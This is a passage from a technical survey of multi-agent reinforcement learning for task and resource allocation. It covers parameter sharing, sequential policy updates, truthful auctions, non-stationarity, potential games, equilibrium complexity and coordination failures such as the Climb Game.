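Learning has done well against simple classical methods in at least one such problem. *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates fleets of unmanned boats with different capabilities. Some tasks need one type of boat, some need any boat with a certain capability, and others need a group with sufficient combined capabilities. Storms slow the boats and interrupt communication. In each of 18 settings, the learned policy finished all tasks 5% to 16% sooner than the best of four baselines, which included greedy rules and an auction. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

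The baselines estimated travel times for calm weather, while the policy had trained on simulated storms. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of handling different types of boat better. It also lacks an optimal solution as a reference, which *SADCHER* (2025) included in its tests of learned schedulers for robots with different skills. Lin and colleagues' policy is a single network that receives each boat's capabilities as input, rather than a specialised policy for each agent, and it worked with ten types of boat after training on three to five.

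### The cost of a shared policy

When ten agents share parameters, their common network gets ten times as much experience as it would from one agent. But agents that receive the same input must then follow the same policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) constructed a game in which this greatly reduces the team's reward. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise it earns nothing.

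The agents observe nothing, so a shared policy is just a probability p of choosing 1. Each of the two winning combinations occurs with probability pⁿᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿᐟ², and the expected reward is

2 · [p(1 − p)]ⁿᐟ².

A shared policy's expected reward is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. The best possible reward is 1, so a shared policy achieves at most one eighth of the optimum with four agents and about 0.2% with ten.

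Adding an agent label to the network's input removes this limit. The shared policy can then be "choose 0 if your label is at most n/2, and 1 otherwise". Separate networks also remove it, since each agent can learn its own constant choice. However, the solution may still be hard to find, because agents that start by choosing at random win only 2/2ⁿ of their trials, or about one in 524,000 with 20 agents. Separate networks also need more data, because each one learns only from its own agent's experience.

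*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measures this trade-off with one game that rewards agents for choosing different actions and another that rewards them for choosing the same action. The agents see one another's previous actions. Each episode lasts 10 steps, and training lasts 10,000 steps. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

| Agents | Different actions: separate networks | Different actions: shared | Different actions: shared with label | Same action: separate networks | Same action: shared | Same action: shared with label |
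|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Labels helped much less than they could in theory. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, which arise when two agents see the same thing but should act differently, so their updates push the same weights in opposite directions. When the researchers removed the observations and gave the network only the label, the conflict almost disappeared and rewards in the first game rose. Most tasks require observations, so their method, HyperMARL, uses a second network that turns each label into weights for that agent's policy. It was competitive with six alternatives across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents.

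Results in larger simulations also depend on the task. In *Prism* (2026), agents that shared parameters outperformed agents with separate networks in StarCraft battles because they learned more from the same data, but they did worse when each agent controlled a different part of a robot's body. On the irregular Ingolstadt road network, MPLight, whose junctions share one network, was slower than independent Q-learning, although the methods also differed in other ways. As a compromise, Hu and colleagues propose an algorithm that measures how much agents differ during training and adjusts which of them share parameters.

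### Updating one agent at a time

Separate networks create another difficulty, because the team can do worse when all agents improve their policies at once. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents choose numbers a₁ and a₂, and the team's reward is a₁ · a₂. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and learns the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward starts at −0.0625.

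Suppose an agent can move its mean by at most 1 per update. Agent 2's mean is positive, so agent 1 raises its own to 0.75. If agent 2 updates at the same time, it responds to agent 1's old, negative mean by lowering its own to −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If agent 2 instead waits for agent 1's update, it raises its own mean to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.9375.

Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea: Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO) and Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO). In each round the agents update in random order, and each takes into account the new policies of those before it. The method rests on the advantage A of a joint action, which is the difference between its expected result and that of the current policy. For any order of the agents,

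A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(a₁, …, aₙ),

where Aⱼ is what agent j's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it, while those after it still follow their current policies. This holds in every cooperative game, whereas VDN and QMIX assume a particular form for the team's value.

In the exact version of the algorithm, each agent maximises its expected Aⱼ minus a penalty C · D. D measures how far the new policy departs from the old one in the state where they differ most, and

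C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)².

An agent that keeps its old policy scores zero, so each agent can score at least zero. Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's improvement is at least the sum of these scores. The team's expected total reward therefore never falls from one round to the next.

The guarantee does not cover the speed of improvement. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, C is 39,600, which allows only tiny steps. The exact version also needs the advantage of every joint action in every state. HATRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average change in policy, HAPPO uses PPO's clipping, and both estimate advantages from data, so neither fully inherits the guarantee. Even the exact version is guaranteed only to approach Nash equilibria, which can be poor. In the earlier game where two agents earn 2 if both choose *a* and 1 if both choose *b*, it can stop with both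 choosing *b*, because neither agent gains by switching alone.

In three StarCraft scenarios, HATRPO and HAPPO showed no visible benefit over MAPPO, since all three reached a win rate of 100%. With simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, HATRPO and HAPPO both beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, and their lead grew with the number of agents. In two of these tasks, HATRPO did worse with parameter sharing than without it but still beat MAPPO, which suggests that separate networks account for only part of the gain. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similar results for a wider family of sequential methods on six benchmarks, none of which is an allocation problem. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), HAPPO has the drawback that it cannot update agents in parallel, so a team of 100 needs 100 consecutive updates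 per round.

### When different behaviour pays

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out which team rewards make specialisation worthwhile in task allocation. In their model, N agents with equal abilities each divide one unit of effort among M tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer function combines the scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward when agents can choose different divisions, minus the best reward when all must choose the same one.

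Suppose two agents, each with one unit of effort, face two tasks. A task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents split their effort equally, the reward is 0.5. If each takes a different task, the reward is 1, so specialising gains 0.5. When a task's score is instead the smallest effort any agent puts into it, as when every agent has to help, specialising gains nothing.

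| A task's score | The team's reward | Gain if agents can split their effort | Gain if each must choose one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lowest task score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest effort | Average task score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Lowest task score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Average task score | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest effort | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | Highest task score | 0 | 0 |

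In general, whether there is a gain depends on the curvature of the inner function. If the function favours even contributions (Schur-concave), the gain is zero when agents can split their effort. If it strictly favours uneven contributions and the team's reward rises with every task score, the gain is positive unless every optimal uniform plan sends all the agents to a single task.

Amir and colleagues compared agents that had separate networks with agents that shared one. In a game with four agents and four tasks, learning agents reproduced the predicted gains. The theory also predicted where specialisation would help in simulations with movement, such as one in which agents travel to several goals. The advantage of separate networks disappeared once agents with a shared network could sense one another, because their observations then differed enough for them to take different roles. A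 task that requires specialisation therefore doesn't always require separate networks. The theory covers a single decision, and how it interacts with a system's dynamics is still an open question.

Too much diversity can also do harm. Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure diversity as the average difference between agents' action distributions when they receive the same observations. Their algorithm slightly varies a target for this number during training and moves it in whichever direction improves the reward. With three agents and three goals, diversity settled at about 1.2 to 1.3, compared with about 0.8 for two goals and close to zero for one. In a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, rewards fell as unregulated diversity rose, and performance collapsed with the heaviest ball.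 The new algorithm performed about as well as the best of nine fixed targets, each of which required a separate training run.

### Conflicting objectives and the price of anarchy

Agents that belong to different owners may not share a reward at all. In a classic example from the economist Arthur Pigou, commuters choose between two roads. The long road always takes one hour, and the short road takes x hours if a fraction x of the commuters use it. The short road never takes longer than the long one, so selfish commuters all choose it, and the average journey takes one hour. If a planner sent a fraction x to the short road, the average would be

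x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, which here is 4/3.

More training does not close this gap if each agent's reward is minus its own travel time, because such agents should learn the equilibrium. Agents that receive the total travel time as a team reward can learn the even split. But the long road then takes an hour and the short road 30 minutes, so anyone on the long road could save almost 30 minutes by switching. The team policy therefore works only if one operator controls all the vehicles. The classical remedy is a toll on the short road equivalent to half an hour of travel. No commuter then gains by switching roads at x = 1/2, so selfish choice leads to the best division.

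### Truthful auctions

A related problem is that users may lie to an allocator that asks what they need. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction makes honesty each user's best choice. It selects the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each user the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive.

The earlier example had 10 processors and three computing jobs. Job A needs 6 processors and is worth 12, while B and C need 5 each and are worth 9 each. With honest bids, B and C win. Without B, the other owners would get a value of 12 from running A, but with B they get 9 from running C. B's owner therefore pays the difference of 3, and so does C's. If B's owner bid only 2, A would win and B's owner would lose a profit of 6. If A's owner bid 20, A would win but its owner would pay 18 for something worth 12. The auction leads to the best choice here, which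 no single price per processor did.

The general argument is short. If the auction selects allocation x, user i's profit is

vᵢ(x) + (the others' reported value of x) − hᵢ,

where vᵢ is the user's true value and hᵢ is the most that the others could have without user i. User i cannot influence hᵢ. If the user is honest, the auction chooses x to maximise exactly the sum of the other two terms, so no lie can do better, whatever the others report.

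This guarantee holds only if users know their own values, can pay, and do not collude, and if the auction finds the true optimum. If the allocation is only approximate, the same payments can reward lying. If the owners of B and C collude by both bidding 12, they win and pay nothing.

A learned policy has no such guarantee unless its designer builds one in. Suppose agents trained on honest users learn to divide bandwidth in proportion to reported weights. User 1, whose true weight is 1, can report 4 and receive 5 units instead of 2. The other two users then get 2.5 each, and total utility drops from 6.24 to 5.27. A central optimiser that uses the same reports produces the same misallocation, so the weakness comes from the lack of incentives to report truthfully rather than from learning. Training the policy against simulated liars would only test it against the lies in the simulation. The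 improvement guarantee of Kuba and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that all agents have the same reward.

### Experiments with shared resources

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a congested road, is open to a group, but each member's use leaves less for the others. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) covers experiments in which self-interested learners, mostly Q-learners, play simplified games with similar conflicts.

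One is the public goods game. Each of n players contributes an amount aᵢ between 0 and 1 to a pool, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally. Player i earns

(r/n) · (a₁ + … + aₙ) − aᵢ.

Restraint in using a common resource has the same structure, since one user gives something up and everyone benefits. With five players and r = 3, each earns 2 if all contribute fully. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute fully earns 2.4, but if nobody contributes, all earn nothing. In studies on a spatial grid, Q-learners began to cooperate at lower values of r/n than players who imitated successful neighbours. Cooperation was strongest with a low learning rate, which gives past experience more weight, and a high discount factor. Letting players opt out of the game lowered the r/n threshold for cooperation further.

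The minority game is closer to allocation. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two options, such as going to a bar or staying at home, and those in the minority win. With five players, at most two can win, and an average of 1.56 win if all choose at random. In one experiment, Q-learners observed how many players had gone to the bar in the previous round, and a "temperature" setting controlled how randomly they acted. At moderate temperatures, players who valued both experience and future rewards reached the best possible coordination. Most settled on one option each while a single player kept switching, which benefited everyone except that player. At low temperatures, the players got stuck in partly coordinated patterns, and at high temperatures they used the resource less efficiently than if they had chosen at random. In earlier studies, players who observed only their own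 past actions kept producing large fluctuations.

Selfish learners can thus share a resource well without a central planner or payments, but only with suitable settings and information. An operator who does not own the agents can set a toll or auction rules, but cannot choose the agents' learning rates or discount factors. Neither game includes a stock that shrinks with overuse, so the results do not show whether such learners would preserve a fishery.

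## Non-stationarity: learning while the others learn

An agent's environment is non-stationary if the results of an action in a given state change over time. This can happen because of external changes, such as a rise in demand, or because the other agents are also learning and changing their behaviour. The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning does not hold when other agents are learning. Whether the group still converges depends mainly on how the agents' rewards are related.

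### External change and change through learning

Rush hours, broken detectors and road incidents happen regardless of what the agents have learned, and a single learner would face them too. A designer can sometimes make the environment stationary again by adding the missing variable, such as the time of day, to the observations.

Learning by other agents works differently. If agent i takes action aᵢ in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ is, from that agent's point of view,

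Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = sum over the others' actions b of π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, b),

where π(b | s) is the probability that the others choose b. The physics of the system, P, stays the same, but Pᵢ changes whenever the others update π. Adding their policies to the observations is rarely practical, since each may be a neural network with thousands of weights.

If the other agents stop learning, π is fixed, and an agent that sees the full state faces an ordinary Markov decision process. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen and wrong when they are all learning during training. An engineer can distinguish drift caused by the other agents' learning from external drift by freezing every agent except one, because any drift that remains is external. Policies that stop learning before installation,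 as in most of the traffic signal experiments, face non-stationarity from other agents' learning only during training.

### Two transmitters and two channels

Suppose two transmitters each choose one of two radio channels at every step. A transmitter receives a reward of 1 if it is alone on its channel and 0 if they collide. Both start on channel 1. The best response to the other being on channel 1 is to move to channel 2. If both respond at once, they collide on channel 2, then both move back. They keep colliding forever, even though each chooses the best response to the other's last action. If they take turns instead, transmitter 1 moves to channel 2, transmitter 2 stays on channel 1, and both receive a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

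Let q be the probability that transmitter 2 uses channel 1. For transmitter 1, channel 1 is worth 1 − q and channel 2 is worth q. At q = 0.9, channel 1 is worth 0.1 and channel 2 is worth 0.9. If transmitter 2 learns to avoid channel 1 and q falls to 0.1, the two values swap, though the channels haven't changed.

Q-learning agents can fall into the same cycle. Suppose two agents both value channel 1 at 0.6 and channel 2 at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future rewards. Two collisions lower their estimates for channel 1 to 0.486, so both agents switch. A collision on channel 2 then lowers those estimates to 0.45, and both switch back. The estimates decline towards zero, although each agent would earn 1 if they used different channels.

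Random exploration soon ends this particular cycle. If each agent picks a channel at random 10% of the time, the two choose different channels in 9.5% of steps. With estimates of 0.486 and 0.45, one such step makes them prefer different channels.

### Why the convergence proof fails

The proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. It also requires fixed rewards and transition probabilities. The updates then aim, on average, at one fixed set of values Q*, and a full round of exact updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. When other agents learn, Q* moves. If it moves by up to δ per round, the proof guarantees only that

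new error ≤ γ · (old error) + δ,

so the error can stay as high as δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a drift of 0.1 per round, that is an error of 1. The error would vanish if the other agents settled down, but they are in the same position and may not settle until this agent does.

Shrinking learning rates make it harder for an agent to keep up with changes in the others' policies. With a rate of 1/t at step t, its estimate is the average of everything observed so far. If the others follow one policy for 10,000 steps and then switch, the agent needs another 10,000 steps to move its estimate halfway to the new value.

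Stored experience also becomes outdated. Deep Q-networks and MADDPG keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. If half the records for channel 1 date from when q was 0.9 and half from when it was 0.1, their average reward is 0.5, but the expected reward at the current q of 0.1 is 0.9. An agent can correct for this by weighting each record by the current probability of the other agent's recorded action, divided by its probability when the record was made. Successes on channel 1 from when q was 0.9 then count 9 times and collisions one ninth, which raises the average for those records from 0.1 to 0.9. But the agent must know the other's policy at both times, and a few heavily weighted records make the estimate noisy.

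### Games with a potential

Some allocation problems have a structure that rules out endless cycles if users move one at a time. In a congestion game, each user chooses among resources, and a resource r costs each of its users dᵣ(k) when k users share it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every such game has a potential,

Φ = sum over resources r of [dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(nᵣ)],

where nᵣ is the number of users on r. If one user moves from road r to road m, Φ loses the term dᵣ(nᵣ) and gains dₘ(nₘ + 1). The difference is exactly the change in that user's own cost, so every move that benefits the mover lowers Φ. There are only finitely many allocations, so the moves must end, and they end at a Nash equilibrium.

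In the channel example, with rewards instead of costs, the potential is 1 if the transmitters collide and 2 if they separate. If one transmitter switches channels after a collision, the potential rises from 1 to 2. If both switch at once, it stays at 1, and Rosenthal's argument does not cover such simultaneous moves.

Simultaneous learning can work when agents take small steps. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to stochastic games. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent changes its policy, a common function Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's value. The gradient of each agent's value with respect to its own policy therefore equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. When all the agents follow their own gradients at once, they jointly take one step uphill on Φ,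 which stays fixed even though each agent's environment keeps changing.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents reach a joint policy from which none can gain more than ε by deviating. The number of updates is at most proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 or 64, respectively. The constants are large. For the two transmitters with γ = 0.9, the theorem's step size is about 0.00014, and its bound for ε = 0.1 is about 5.8 billion updates. But if the transmitters start by choosing channel 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, exact gradient steps of that size separate them after about 1,700 updates.

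If both learners start with the same probability, they stay equal and approach 1/2, where they collide half the time. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better against a rival that chooses at random. But any small difference between them grows, so sampling noise would separate them. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) links this kind of instability to economic efficiency. In its two-player, two-action examples, an equilibrium with random choices is unstable if some other outcome is better for both players. If no outcome is better for both, the learners stay near the equilibrium without converging to it.

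### Which allocation problems qualify

A team with a single shared reward plays a Markov potential game if every agent sees the full state, because the team's value is the potential. Users with separate rewards also play one if they play a congestion game in every state and their choices do not affect the next state. Demand for the channels can still vary, as long as the users' choices do not affect it.

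A potential in each state is not enough if actions affect the next state. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A earns 2 per step in state 0 and agent B earns 2 per step in state 1. Each chooses 0 or 1, and the state switches if their choices differ. Rewards within a state do not depend on the actions, so each state is trivially a potential game. But A benefits from keeping the system in state 0 and B from moving it to state 1, so each agent can defeat any deterministic policy the other adopts. Traffic signals with local rewards may have a similar conflict.

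*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) covers systems that only roughly have a potential, in that the change in the potential Φ may differ from the change in an agent's value by up to α. In one application, self-interested players send jobs to machines whose states change at random and independently of one another. Each player sees the state and its own cost, and all of them learn while the system runs without restarts. Earlier work on this kind of learning guaranteed only eventual convergence, whereas Etesami bounds how much a player could gain by deviating, averaged over the first T steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, one part of this bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. Another part does not shrink as T grows, and it is larger when α is larger or when one player's action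 affects the next state more strongly. The guarantee is therefore weak for systems in which queues respond strongly to each decision.

These results assume that agents observe the full state. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, it is an open problem whether the potential still exists when each agent observes only part of the state, so the theory does not directly cover signals that observe only their own queues.

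A game with a potential can still have a price of anarchy, meaning that its equilibrium may be worse than the best allocation. Suppose two commuters choose between a long road that takes 65 minutes and a short one that takes 30 minutes for one car or 60 for two. Both take the short road, for a total of 120 minutes, because switching would add 5 minutes to either commuter's trip. If they split up, the total is 95. The potential is 90 when both take the short road and 95 when they split up, so learners that minimise it move away from the better allocation. The best allocation can also be hard to compute centrally. Meyers and Schulz (2008) showed that minimising total cost is NP-hard in many kinds of congestion game.

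### The limits of uncoupled learning

In general games, independent learning has limits that a better algorithm of the same kind cannot remove. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. They consider smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to current strategies. No uncoupled rule of this type converges stably to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium.

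One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player i who succeeds earns either 1 or a number aᵢ close to 1, depending on which of the two actions it chose. In equilibrium, player 1 must choose its first action with the probability that leaves player 3 indifferent, which is a₃/(a₃ + 1). Player 1's equilibrium strategy thus depends entirely on player 3's payoffs. The proof then runs as follows:

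1. If all the aᵢ are 1, every player chooses the first action with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.
2. For any y near 1/2, the game with a₃ = y/(1 − y) and the other two numbers unchanged has its equilibrium at (y, 1/2, 1/2). A convergent rule must leave player 1's strategy unchanged there.
3. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave its strategy unchanged at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, where this point is not an equilibrium.
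4. Near the original equilibrium, player 1's adjustment therefore does not respond to a small error in its own strategy. The same holds for players 2 and 3.
5. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium thus has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires all of them to have negative real parts, which is a contradiction.

The obstacle to convergence is that players lack information about each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in special families such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the other's. A shared team reward also reveals the other agents' payoffs, so no payoff information like a₃ stays hidden.

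Memory and randomness weaken the result. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no one randomizes, wherever one exists. In one such rule, a player repeats an action if no one changed actions between the last two periods and the player's own action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. This random search scales badly. With ten users and ten channels, random choices put every user on a different channel about once in 2,800 tries, and the users must then repeat that exact allocation by chance, which has a probability of one in 10 billion.

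*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) discusses a less wasteful approach. Uncoupled players can reach the equilibrium of the three-player game above if their learning rule has extra internal variables, which let each player anticipate how the others' strategies will change.

Even when a learning rule can use everyone's payoffs, the steps that make it converge may be hard to compute. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe two families of rules that converge in almost all two-player games. The simplest rule moves in a straight line towards a chosen equilibrium, but calculating the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge has steps that are hard to compute, unless equilibria themselves are easy to compute. They give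 reasons why standard proof techniques are unlikely to settle the conjecture.

### Hard and easy equilibria

Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. No fast algorithm is known for these hardest problems. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) showed that computing an approximate equilibrium in a stochastic game is also PPAD-complete.

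A weaker target is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint policy that may be coordinated by a shared random signal. No agent can gain by opting out in advance and following its own policy. In the channel example, a coin toss could decide who gets channel 1. Agents can find such an equilibrium efficiently in a one-shot game, even by learning independently. In a stochastic game, their ability to do so depends on whether the policy may change from step to step.

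| Target | One-shot game | Stochastic game, same policy at every step | Stochastic game, policy may vary by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard | Polynomial time |

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved the hardness result for coarse correlated equilibria. It holds even for two players who take turns and need only a rough approximation. When only one player acts in each state, there is nothing to correlate, so the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The result left open whether games with simultaneous actions were easier. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete when both players affect the rewards but only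 one controls the transitions, with two actions each. These worst-case results rule out a fast general algorithm, unless every problem in PPAD is easy, but the allocation problem in a particular road network or data centre may still be easy to solve.

### V-learning

V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, developed for games with episodes of H steps, reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium with independent learners. For each state s and step h, an agent keeps a value estimate Vₕ(s) and a separate algorithm for choosing actions. That algorithm guarantees an average reward close to that of the best single action in hindsight, however the rewards change between visits, so it does not need a stationary environment. After each action, the agent updates

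Vₕ(s) ← (1 − α) Vₕ(s) + α [ r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + β ],

where β is a bonus that encourages exploration and α is (H + 1)/(H + t) on the t-th visit.

The estimates do not depend on actions, so their number does not grow with the number of agents. With S states, H steps per episode and at most A actions per agent, V-learning needs about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier centralised method needed about H⁴S²/ε² times the number of joint actions. For ten agents with ten actions each, 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 1 (out of a maximum total reward of 10), these formulas give 10⁸ episodes for V-learning and 10¹⁸ for the centralised method. Even 10⁸ episodes would be practical only in a fast simulator.

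In use, the agents mix policies from different points in training, because the average of the learners' policies can converge when the latest ones do not. Which policy they follow depends on the states they have visited and a shared random seed. In a zero-sum example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a measure of distance from the equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 steps while the reward stayed at zero, so a plot of rewards would have looked stable. Daskalakis and colleagues later designed an algorithm whose policies depend only on the current state and step, but it also needs shared randomness.

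In the two-channel game, each transmitter must earn at least 1/2 on average in a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is because the other transmitter spends at least half its time on one of the two channels, so always using the other channel would earn at least 1/2. The transmitters therefore can't collide all the time, but they can still collide half the time.

### Remedies in practice

A centralised critic receives every agent's action, so it doesn't need to average over what the others might do. For the two channels, it learns a value of 1 for separate choices and 0 for a collision, and these values are correct for any q. But in longer tasks, values also depend on the policies the agents will follow later, so the critic's target still changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* argues that stored experience also remains a problem. This claim is too strong for one-step updates,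 because the recorded reward and next state stay valid for a given joint action, and the training algorithm can recompute the next actions from current policies. Simultaneous policy updates do remain a problem, since two transmitters with perfect critics would still switch channels together if their policies changed in large enough steps.

With alternating updates, one agent learns while the others keep their policies fixed, so the single-agent proof applies during its turn. In a congestion game, a sequence of such turns ends at an equilibrium, but in other games it may not. For example, if transmitter 2 is replaced by a jammer that earns 1 for every collision, the remaining transmitter changes channel, the jammer follows, and they repeat this forever. As with HAPPO, taking turns is slow with many agents, and someone has to organise it. In one of Etesami's algorithms, all agents instead keep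 their policies fixed while they collect data and then update together. This makes the data within each round consistent, but convergence still depends on small steps and an approximate potential.

Giving agents different learning rates has a similar effect to taking turns, because the slow agents barely change while a fast one learns. Suppose both transmitters start by choosing channel 1 with probability 0.9 and follow the gradient of their expected reward, with step sizes of 0.2 and 0.02. The fast one abandons channel 1 within six updates, and the slow one, which had begun to leave, returns to it. At equal rates, their probabilities would have stayed equal. However, the slow agent's environment still changes, and the whole system learns only as fast as its slowest member. Slow learning also makes it harder to adapt to the other kind of non-stationarity, external changes such as a shift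 in demand.

An agent can also model the others and respond to what it expects them to do. If both transmitters are on channel 1 and only transmitter 1 predicts that its rival will leave, transmitter 1 stays and the two separate. If both make this prediction, both stay and collide again. A model of another agent goes out of date as that agent learns, and building one requires observing the agent's actions, which is difficult in a large network. The anticipatory rules for the three-player game show that prediction can stabilise learning in some cases. For methods that try to influence how other agents learn, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists no convergence guarantee.

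## Coordination failures and unstable training

Agents that learn together can settle on a joint policy that is stable but poor. Performance can also fall during training after it has risen, and results can differ widely between seeds, the random starting points of training runs. These three problems need different solutions. For example, saving the best policy from a run protects against a later decline, but it doesn't help if every policy in the run was poor.

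### The Climb Game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced a small game that isolates the first fault. Two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same reward:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
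| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose A, but early in training both act almost at random. Against a random partner, agent 1 earns on average −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C, while agent 2 earns −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore learn to choose C, the safe action, and earn 5. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this relative overgeneralisation, where agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against arbitrary partners.

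From there the agents improve one at a time. While agent 1 keeps choosing C, agent 2 switches to B, which raises the reward to 6. Agent 1 then switches to B as well, which raises it to 7. They stop there because neither agent can gain by switching alone. Exploration rarely helps. If each agent picks at random 10% of the time, an agent that tries A finds the other choosing B 93% of the time, and the reward is −30. Both try A in the same round only once in 900 rounds on average.

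Claus and Boutilier argued that Q-learners in such games almost surely reach an equilibrium if their learning rates and exploration decline suitably. Their argument does not establish which equilibrium the learners reach, and declining exploration makes each later improvement slower. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that keep a separate value for every joint action. These agents can learn that the reward is 11 when both choose A, but they still rate their own actions by averaging over the partner's past actions, so they performed much like independent learners.

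A centralised critic has the same limitation. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a centralised critic has the same expected policy gradient in this game as independent learning, and that both methods ended with the agents choosing C. Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms on the game with 30 seeds each. Two central learners that treat the pair of actions as a single action always found the reward of 11. The actor-critic methods with separate policies mostly did not find it, and several typically stopped at 7.

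DCMAC, one of the methods that stopped at 7, gives every agent all the available information but chooses each agent's action independently, so missing information cannot be why it stopped there. When one agent chooses A, the other chooses B, and they earn −30, the joint learners lower the value of that pair only. DCMAC instead makes the first agent less likely to choose A and the second less likely to choose B, whatever the partner does.

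Optimistic learners give less weight to bad results, on the assumption that the partner caused them. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), a version of MAPPO with optimistic updates reached the payoff of 11, but ordinary MAPPO did not. Optimism can mislead when bad results come from chance. If both agents choosing B paid 14 half the time and nothing otherwise, the average would still be 7, but an agent that remembered only the best result would prefer B to the choice that pays 11.

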